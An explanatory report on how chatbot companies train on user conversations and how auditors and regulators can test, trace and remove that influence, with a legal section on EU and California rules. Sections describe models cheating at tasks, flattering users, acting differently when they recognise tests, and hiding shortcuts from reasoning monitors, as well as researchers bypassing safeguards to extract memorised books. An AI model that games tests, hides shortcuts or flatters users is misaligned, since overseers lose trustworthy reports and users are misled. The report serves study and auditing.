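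This preference can be very weak. If the trained model picks green tokens 51% of the time, a simple count needs about 45,000 tokens to reach a z of 4.2. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that the trace is hard to detect in ordinary output text, but describes a more sensitive test. That test detected the watermark when no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data carried it, and the probability of such a result by chance alone was about one in 100,000.

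A chatbot company could use a different key for each checkpoint, then test which checkpoints' replies had influenced a later model. This would help fill gaps in the company's own record. An outsider without the keys could not run the test, and the company could not use its keys to recognise text from a rival's chatbot.

People who own training text can also mark it with invented facts. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, wrote plausible passages about something that does not exist and added them to the training data. A model that can later answer questions about the invention has probably learned from those passages. The method is meant to work even when the owner can only question the model through an API. Longer, more varied and more frequent passages worked better, so one invented detail in one conversation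 would be a weak test.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A watermark is a habit that a developer adds on purpose, but models can also pass on traits that nobody put in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
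2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although none of its new training data mentions animals. Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student came from the same base model, such as GPT-4.1, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher produced data for a Qwen student.

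A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change d, which gives it a love of cats. This changes its number lists by about Jd, where J describes how the model's outputs respond to each weight. A student that starts from the same base and takes one training step to reduce its squared error on those lists changes its weights by

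η · JᵀJd,

where η is a small positive step size. The product of this step with d is η · |Jd|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the data is about, unless d has no effect on the lists. A student with a different base has a different J, so learning the same numbers may move it in an unrelated direction.

### How far subliminal learning reaches

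In later experiments, transfer was much stronger between models that shared a base model, but it sometimes occurred without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports weak transfer between small models with different starting weights, pretraining data and even architectures.

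When the Pythia teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. Among those students, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 percentage points.

Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, and students with the same base then had no consistent advantage. A developer usually has those probabilities only for models it can run itself, whereas chat logs contain just the words.

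Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it depended on the size of the adapter that held the new weights, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. A Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same general instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so adapters cannot be the whole explanation.

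Number lists can also transmit more complicated behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request included a female name. Students that learned from its numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such requests and never for male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its students cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

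Both of these results used the teacher's token probabilities. When the researchers used only the numbers the teacher wrote, the French experiment needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues do not establish how much this matters for commercial training.

Chatbot companies often meet the condition for strong transfer, because they can train a new checkpoint on replies by an earlier one from the same base. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but the logs from those days would also have contained recipes, code and translations. If this kind of transfer occurs in ordinary chats, those replies could pass on the tendency to flatter even after a reviewer removed every flattering reply. Reading them would not show whether they do. The developer would need to know which checkpoint wrote each reply and whether the next model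 shares that checkpoint's base. It could then exclude all of the faulty checkpoint's replies.

### What developers must disclose in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

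The section on user data requires a developer to answer yes or no on whether it trained the model on people's interactions with its AI models, and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it must describe those products in general terms and say whether the data was text, images, audio or video. It does not have to say how many conversations it used, which users they came from, or whether it trained the model to imitate the replies or to learn from ratings.

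Other parts of the template cover some of a model's lineage. Developers must name any published general-purpose model that they modified to make the new one or used to generate synthetic training data, and give some information about unpublished models used to generate such data. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources. For the amount of text, they choose from only three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

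A developer that keeps training a published model on new data must update the summary every six months if the data changes its content, or sooner if the change is significant. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a company could release nearly 900 in six months.

Compliance has been poor so far. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five summaries to assess for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). By August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab gave most of them a C for transparency and a C− to D for usefulness. It found vague statements about synthetic data and had trouble telling which models some summaries covered. Google used one document for a whole family of models, while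 Anthropic published separate ones that showed differences between related models.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). They must describe the sources, say when they collected the data and whether collection continues, and state whether it includes personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). If a developer says yes, the personal information could come from chats, web pages or a purchased dataset.

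xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026. On November 18, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, and the court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law therefore remains in force while the case continues.

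Neither law gives the woman with the hospital bill a way to find out whether a company trained on her conversation. She may learn that the company uses chats, but she cannot verify this without access to its data. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission says it will not check whether particular content was in the training data.

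## Testing and removing what a model learned from conversations

Someone who cannot see a company's records can still test its model. An auditor acting for the woman with the hospital bill might ask whether the company trained on her conversation, whether conversations like hers changed the chatbot's behaviour, and whether the company can remove what the model learned.

### Did the company train on this conversation?

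Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a text was in a model's training data. Training lowers the penalty −log p on the texts the model learns from, so an unusually low penalty on the woman's letter suggests that the model was trained on it. However, any model can predict a standard letter of complaint fairly well, even without training on it. In the strongest tests, researchers therefore train many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles.

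Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 language models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text. They measured each attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

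When the models saw each text once, as is common in pretraining, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, with no steady trend by model size. Repetition made detection easier: a small model that saw half the data twice had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one that saw all of it once. Longer texts and texts seen late in training also tended to be easier to detect. The researchers trained 128 reference models for their small models. An outsider could not do this at the scale of a commercial chatbot and would probably get worse results.

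Some earlier tests seemed more successful because they compared training texts with texts written after the model's training ended. Such a test can tell the two groups apart just by recognising newer subjects. An auditor of chat logs therefore needs to compare them with conversations that come from the same period but that the company is known not to have used for training.

### Stronger signals after fine-tuning

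Post-training uses less data than pretraining and often repeats it, which leaves clearer traces of that data in the model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a test for whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. The test needs only the fine-tuned model and a comparison model, usually the base model it came from. It uses the positions in the text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. Even there, fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of the correct token if the text was in the training data.

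For each of these tokens, the test calculates

δ = log(probability after fine-tuning) − log(probability before).

It then divides the sum of all the rises by the sum of all the falls. If the rises in a letter add up to 1.2 and the falls to 0.3, the score is 4. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence that the letter was in the training data.

The researchers set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of unused texts. On news articles, it found the following shares of the texts that the models had trained on:

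| Model | All weights trained | Only a small adapter trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Guessing would find 1%, so the test barely worked on the GPT-2 model with an adapter. How well the test works therefore depends heavily on the training method, which companies rarely disclose.

As with detectors of model-written text, most flags can still be wrong when few of the texts were used in training. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 of a million conversations. A test that finds 82.6% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 826 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. With a stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 0.1%, Ilić and colleagues identified 33.1% of the articles GPT-2 was trained on. At those rates, the test in this example would produce 331 correct flags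 and 999 false ones.

Pooling evidence helps. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), combining weak signals from many sentences in a document can reliably reveal whether a model trained on it. The same should hold for a user with many conversations. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the AUC for m conversations together is

Φ(√m · Φ⁻¹(AUC for one)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. An AUC of 0.55 for one conversation becomes about 0.90 for a hundred. This assumes that the company used either all of the user's conversations or none, and it may have used only a few.

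These tests usually need the probability of each token in a text the auditor supplies, and commercial chatbots often do not provide those probabilities. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that does not require access to the weights. The test adds similar texts to the prompt and estimates how much more the model could learn from the text being tested. A model already trained on that text should have little left to learn from it.

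Membership inference is also harder for conversations than for ordinary documents because an earlier checkpoint wrote the replies, so a related model can easily predict them even without training on them. The test could also miss a real use. If the company used only the woman's request and scored fresh answers written by the new model, that model may never have been trained to imitate the text of her conversation.

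### Getting memorised text back out

Extraction is a more direct test, in which the auditor tries to make the model reproduce a training text. If a chatbot reproduces the woman's letter with her account number and an odd spelling mistake, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. In the most successful runs on the first Harry Potter book, they recovered these shares of the text almost word for word:

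| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to bypass Claude's and GPT-4.1's safeguards against this kind of copying. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can refuse to repeat a text that its weights contain.

Most of the researchers' experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and they mainly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised. Famous books also appear many times on the web. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the amount of extractable text rose with model size and repetition. A private conversation that enters training once is much harder to extract.

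Failing to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the company did not train on it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their membership test ranked as most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 were. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. Extracting even the easiest would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* (2024) warns that chatbots may repeat personal data that users typed in, as well as data from the web. The experiments with books make this plausible but do not show how often it happens with conversations.

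### Tracing a behaviour to its causes

A company may confirm that it trained a model on a conversation without knowing whether the conversation affected the model's behaviour. Data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. One method, influence functions, estimates how the model would change if the developer removed an example and retrained it, without the developer having to retrain it.

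Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Let f be the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a flattering answer. Removing example z changes f by approximately

(1/n) · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which describes how the loss on z changes with each weight, and ∇f describes how the behaviour changes with each weight. H describes how the average loss curves as the weights change. The weights can move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so H⁻¹ amplifies those directions.

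The calculation is easy for a model with one weight. Suppose a model predicts the length of a letter by averaging the lengths of 100 letters, and the average is 200 words. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for a 300-word letter is 200 − 300 = −100. The formula predicts that removing this letter will lower the average by 1 word, and the exact decrease is 1.01 words.

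For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation of H to study models with up to 52 billion weights. They also had to limit their search of the training data, because computing a gradient for every example takes about as much work as another training pass. They found that the influence on an answer was usually spread over many training texts.

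Influence functions are particularly hard to apply to feedback from users. If a thousand people reward the same kind of flattery, removing one person's feedback changes almost nothing, while removing all of it might change the model's behaviour a lot. Adding up a thousand small estimates can miss this combined effect. In live training, removing an early conversation would also change the model's later answers and therefore the feedback on them, which influence functions don't account for. They are more useful for finding suspicious examples than for proving what caused a behaviour.

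### Leaving out a random group of users

An experiment can identify causes more directly. Before training, the company randomly chooses a group of users, say 5%, and excludes their conversations and ratings from every later use, including training reward models and choosing which checkpoint to release. The company also freezes a copy of the current model and trains two new versions from it. Both are trained on the same new books, code and tests, but only one is also trained on conversations with the remaining users.

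Then all three models answer requests from the excluded users. Suppose the results, with invented numbers, are:

| Model | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 10% |
| New version without conversations | 11% |
| New version with conversations | 16% |

Flattery rose by six percentage points, and the conversations account for five of them. With 1,000 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference between the two new versions is about 1.5 points, so a five-point difference is unlikely to come from the choice of requests. The company should still repeat both training runs with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can produce different models.

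The excluded users' requests are suitable for testing the three models because they are realistic and none of the models has trained on them. These users' conversations also provide the comparison group that membership inference needs, since they come from the same product and period as the conversations the company did use. To see how conversations affect behaviour, the company needs the version trained without any conversations. Excluding 5% of users would not be enough, because the model would learn much the same things from the other 95%.

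A random sample can miss harm to a small group. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who seemed vulnerable. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about 20 from such users, so an auditor would need to test more of their conversations separately.

The company can also use the frozen copy to help check whether users are changing. If it gives the copy to a random group for several months and their ratings fall, the unchanged model cannot be the reason. People may have become more demanding, or their requests may have changed. Keeping users on the old model is expensive for the company and annoying for them, so the group would probably have to be small.

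Training a second version without the conversations costs much less if the company used them only in post-training, because both versions can start from the same base model. If it also used them in pretraining, a clean comparison would require another pretraining run. A smaller model could provide some evidence, but it might learn different things from the same conversations.

### Why an A/B test of satisfaction is not enough

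An ordinary A/B test can show that the new version caused people to give more thumbs-up ratings, but not which part of the training was responsible. The new version may also have learned from better code, a different reward signal or a larger set of expert examples.

If the worry is that users reward bad behaviour, as they did in the A/B test of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, satisfaction alone is also the wrong outcome to measure. The experiment with excluded users can include it, but should also measure things that users cannot judge at the time, such as whether a booking was actually made.

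### A new checkpoint every five hours

If Cursor released a checkpoint in every five-hour cycle, a two-week outside review would end 67 checkpoints after it began, and its report would describe a model that nobody uses any more.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it is also risky. Suppose flattery rises by 0.1 percentage points with each checkpoint. A test with a standard error of 1.5 points would not detect the individual increases, but after two weeks they would add up to 6.7 points. The company should therefore also compare new checkpoints with a frozen one from weeks or months earlier.

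If the company keeps old checkpoints and records which one wrote each reply, reviewers can test those checkpoints later, even after the models are out of service. New tests can reveal properties that earlier tests didn't measure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

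### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons are valid only if the model behaves in tests as it does with users. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered that it might be under evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. In its own tests, Anthropic looked for a stronger connection between awareness and behaviour by examining the model's internal activity. Awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, as cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

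A small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) suggests that the effect can be large. On a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same statement, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

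This awareness could distort the experiment with excluded users if training on conversations made a model better at spotting tests. The version trained on conversations might then look more honest only because it recognized more of the tests. Using realistic requests reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Auditors can also read a model's written reasoning, but training may change what the model writes there without changing what it does. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

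An auditor who counted only the mentions would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the decline. The run was not part of any commercial model, but user ratings could have a similar effect if users can see the reasoning and mark down replies in which the model admits to a shortcut. Auditors therefore need to check the finished work as well as the reasoning.

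### Retraining without the conversation

The most reliable way to remove a conversation is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model learned from it and train again without it. If the company used the conversation only in post-training, it can keep the base model and repeat the later stages. If the conversation was in the pretraining data, the company has to retrain the model from the beginning.

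Live training makes it difficult to remove a conversation's influence, even by retraining. Suppose a conversation affected a checkpoint in January, and the user asks for its removal in April. Users talked to every checkpoint in between, and those conversations might have gone differently if the January checkpoint had been different. The company can retrain on the other recorded conversations, but it cannot find out what users would have said to checkpoints trained without the removed one.

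*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs less computation, provided the developer prepares for deletion in advance. The developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. To delete a conversation, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. If the developer saved checkpoints during training, it may not have to repeat all of that model's training.

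With 20 equal shards, one deletion affects 5% of the data. Requests from many users soon remove most of this advantage. If k requests fall on S shards at random, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ.

Ten deletion requests affect about 40% of the 20 shards, and fifty affect about 92%. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and running 20 large models for every reply would be expensive. Separate adapters on one shared base model would be cheaper, but retraining them would not remove anything from the base model.

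### When forgotten data returns

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead of retraining it. In a simple version, the developer trains the model to lower

loss on text to keep − λ · loss on text to forget,

where λ sets the strength of the forgetting. This makes the unwanted text less probable while trying to preserve everything else. But the loss −log p can grow without limit, so too much of this training damages the model. The right target is also not a probability of zero. A model that had never seen the woman's letter would still give it some ordinary probability, and an unusually low one could itself reveal that the company had tried to remove it.

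More seriously, unlearning may hide information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general abilities. After unlearning, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers rounded each weight to fit in four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely undid it.

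Further training can also bring back forgotten material. Hu and colleagues reported in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025) that training on general information about Harry Potter could make a model reproduce passages it had supposedly forgotten, even though the new texts did not contain those passages. Developers routinely compress chatbot checkpoints and train them further, so a deleted detail could return without anyone trying to recover it.

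Leaving data out of training is more robust than removing what a model learned from it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted relearning the subject through up to 300 million tokens of further training on it, far more than models treated with existing methods of removing knowledge after training could withstand. The experiment covered a broad subject rather than one person's conversation, but its result is a good reason to honour opt-outs before training.

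A company also needs a good test to confirm that unlearning worked. On encyclopaedic text, the membership test by Ilić and colleagues found 66.3% of the training examples in GPT-2, while the previous best method found only 17.5%. An auditor using the older method could have passed a model that still had clear traces of the data. A membership test that finds nothing is therefore weaker proof of deletion than a record of retraining without the conversation.

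### Later models keep what they learned

Deleting a conversation from one model does not change other models already trained on that model's outputs. Suppose checkpoint A learns from a woman's letter and then writes 10,000 sample letters, and the company trains checkpoint B on them. Unlearning her letter in A does not change B's weights. A search of B's training data for her name may find nothing, even if the sample letters have the tone she preferred.

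Her choice can also affect B through a reward model that scores B's answers. Removing her conversation completely would mean retraining the reward model, then B, and then every model that learned from either. The company needs provenance records to find these models. Filtering the sample letters would not be a reliable substitute, since in the experiments on subliminal learning, traits passed through data that seemed unrelated to them.

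Models often lose the details of a single conversation as training continues. Hayes and colleagues found that models tended to forget texts from early in training, at least as far as membership inference could detect. But a preference that many users share can persist or grow over several rounds of training, even after those details are lost. Deletion is therefore easier to justify as a way to protect one person's private information than as a way to reverse a behavior the model learned from thousands of people.

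### What companies could disclose

Some of these obstacles would remain even if a company gave an auditor full access. Others exist only because outsiders lack information or tools that the company has or could create.

| The auditor's task | What the company could provide | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a conversation entered training | Training records, token probabilities and the base model | Conversations that have lost their link to an account; indirect uses through other models |
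| Find the cause of a behaviour | Results from versions trained with and without conversations | The contribution of one conversation; rare harms |
| Review a model that changes every few hours | Old checkpoints and a record of when each was in use | Models that behave differently in tests |
| Confirm a deletion | Records of retraining and a list of later models | Proof that approximate unlearning removed the information |

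Privacy International criticises large developers for their secrecy about training data. Developers have some legitimate reasons for this secrecy, since publishing training records could expose other users' conversations, and token probabilities can help competitors copy a model. But a company could let an independent auditor run the tests on the company's systems and publish only the results. For example, the auditor could report how a model changed when the company trained it without user conversations, and would not need to publish any of those conversations.

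## What privacy regulators say about training on conversations

A privacy regulator can demand a company's records, stop it from using data and sometimes order it to delete a model, whereas an independent auditor needs the company's consent. The regulator's powers cover personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has some of the most detailed rules. Each EU country has its own regulator, and a company with a European headquarters answers mainly to the regulator in the country where that headquarters is located. For many of the largest technology companies, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

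In September 2024, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB replied with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which gives regulators a framework for judging individual cases but does not decide any of them.

### The legal basis for training

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. One basis is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent but does require the company to weigh its own interest against people's rights. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest for ChatGPT. The EU regulators' taskforce on ChatGPT listed training on users' prompts separately from the original training, according to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. A company therefore needs a legal basis for training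 on a conversation even if it already has one for using the conversation to answer the user.

A claim of legitimate interest has to pass a three-step test. The company must first name an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real. This step is easy to meet, since the EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of such an interest.

The company must then show that it needs the personal data. It fails this step if it could achieve its aim as effectively without such data. It must also justify the amount it uses. In the experiments with SDPO, researchers got modest improvements from 14,000 selected conversations. A company that wants to train on hundreds of millions would have to explain why a smaller sample, or conversations with paid volunteers, would not be enough.

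The last step is to weigh the company's interest against those of the people in the data. Suppose the woman with the hospital bill lives in Dublin. The financial details in her conversation count against the company because the EDPB regards such data as highly private, while a benefit to her, such as a better chatbot, counts in its favour. Regulators should also consider whether she could reasonably expect the training. For models that adapt to what users type, the EDPB suggests asking whether the data changes only that user's service or the service for everyone. A user who tells a chatbot to write more gently expects gentler replies herself, but may not expect her request to change strangers' replies.

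The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's data use, its effect on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. The case concerned data for personalised advertising, some of it from outside Meta's own services, so it does not settle whether a chatbot company may train on chats. But a company that cites product improvement must still show that this interest outweighs users' rights.

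### What users must know beforehand

A company has to tell people how it will use their data, but the EDPB warns regulators not to assume that people expect a use just because it appears in a privacy policy.

Constantin's report on the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations relied on another CJEU ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU body, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. It collected their comments and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The SRB had not told them that Deloitte might receive their comments.

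The court held that the SRB should have told them, even if Deloitte could not identify anyone. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Clarifies Concepts of Personal and Pseudonomysed Data* (2025) explains that the duty depends on whether the controller itself could identify people when it collected their data. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For ChatGPT, that is OpenAI, which can link conversations to accounts when it collects them. OpenAI therefore cannot excuse failing to inform users on the grounds that its contractors don't see usernames.

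Constantin is right about that principle, but the ruling does not show that OpenAI broke the law. The court applied a separate regulation for EU bodies, though Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the regulation's definition of personal data and its transparency duties match those in the GDPR. The GDPR also lets a company name categories of recipients instead of each one. OpenAI's documents mention service providers, so a regulator would have to decide whether that notice was clear enough and easy enough to find. The SRB case is also not over, because the CJEU sent it back to a lower court to decide a remaining argument about good administration.

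### The right to object

When a company relies on legitimate interest, people can object to the use of their data for reasons specific to their situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override their rights. An opt-out that requires no reason goes further, and the EDPB counts it as a safeguard that can help the company pass the balancing step.

The EDPB also recommends leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights. This is hard to reconcile with live training. In a cycle like Cursor's, a morning conversation can affect a new checkpoint by the afternoon, so someone who objects the next day would be too late for several checkpoints. A company could delay training by a week, but its data would then be off-policy.

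Other suggested safeguards include replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, deleting data in more cases than the law requires, and letting people report when a model repeats their information. Measures the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards.

### Sensitive data and other people

Information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation has extra protection as special category data. To use it, a company needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of a short list of exceptions. The exceptions include explicit consent and information that the person has clearly chosen to make public, which hardly describes a private chat. They do not include legitimate interest.

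The hospital bill is health data, so the woman's conversation falls under these rules. The EDPB left special category data out of its detailed analysis, but it repeated a strict statement from the Meta judgment. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if it contains only one sensitive item.

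Filtering alone could hardly bring chat logs up to that standard. If 2% of a million conversations contain health information and a filter removes 99% of those, 200 remain. The company could argue that it can separate individual conversations, or it could ask every user for explicit consent, but one user's consent does not cover other people she mentions.

Conversations can include information about third parties. If a woman writes that her brother has the same illness as she does, he has not seen the privacy notice, has no account and cannot switch off training. He still has rights under the GDPR, but he can hardly use them if he doesn't know that the conversation exists.

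### Whether the trained model is personal data

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the conversations. The EDPB has said that information about people can remain in the weights in mathematical form, and that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It was responding to developers who argued that weights are only numbers.

For a model to be anonymous, two probabilities must be insignificant for every person whose data the company trained on:

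- the probability that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- the probability that someone could obtain it by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology. It covers each person, so a model with good average results still fails if it has memorised one user's letter.

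A filter that stops a chatbot from repeating private details helps with the second condition but may do nothing for the first. In the experiments that extracted books from commercial models, for example, two of the models held text that their safeguards normally kept them from repeating. The EDPB therefore wants regulators to consider what someone with direct access to the weights could do. A public model also needs more testing than one that only a company's own staff can use.

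A company that claims its model is anonymous has to supply the evidence, including records of its data sources, its privacy measures and its tests against membership inference and extraction. If the documents do not support the claim, a regulator can find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. A result for one checkpoint would not automatically apply to the next, which has been trained on new conversations.

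### When the training was unlawful

A regulator that finds unlawful training can fine the company, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If the company can't separate that data from the rest, the regulator may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. The remedy must be proportionate, so regulators should consider the harm, the seriousness of the breach, the cost and whether retraining the model would be enough.

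The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios for what happens to the model afterwards.

| Scenario | Consequence for later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the same company uses it | The earlier breach may make later use unlawful too; an order to delete the data would prevent its further use |
| The model retains personal data and another company uses it | Regulators should ask whether the second company checked how the developer had trained the model |
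| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model if that involves no personal data, so the earlier breach should not affect its use |

In the third scenario, a feedback loop could lawfully pass on behaviour that a model learned through unlawful training. Suppose a company unlawfully trains checkpoint A on a million conversations, and A learns to flatter people but retains nothing about any individual. People then have new conversations with A. The EDPB says the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of using data collected at this stage. If the company has a valid basis for using the new conversations, it can train checkpoint B on them, and B may learn the same flattery. A regulator could still punish the original breach.

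If A retains personal data, a regulator could order the company to delete it. The EDPB does not discuss whether such an order would also apply to B. If B was trained only on A's output and contains no personal data, the GDPR would give little reason to delete B.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes would state expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent. They were still a proposal in late November 2026, when *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reported on a survey of 114 senior compliance staff in Ireland's financial sector. Of these, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent.

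In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), the privacy activist Max Schrems warns that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use".

The Commission's text would change the legal basis less than these reactions suggest, because the EDPB already accepts that legitimate interest can justify training. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, and people's right to object would become unconditional. However, companies could more easily defend a practice that they must now justify case by case.

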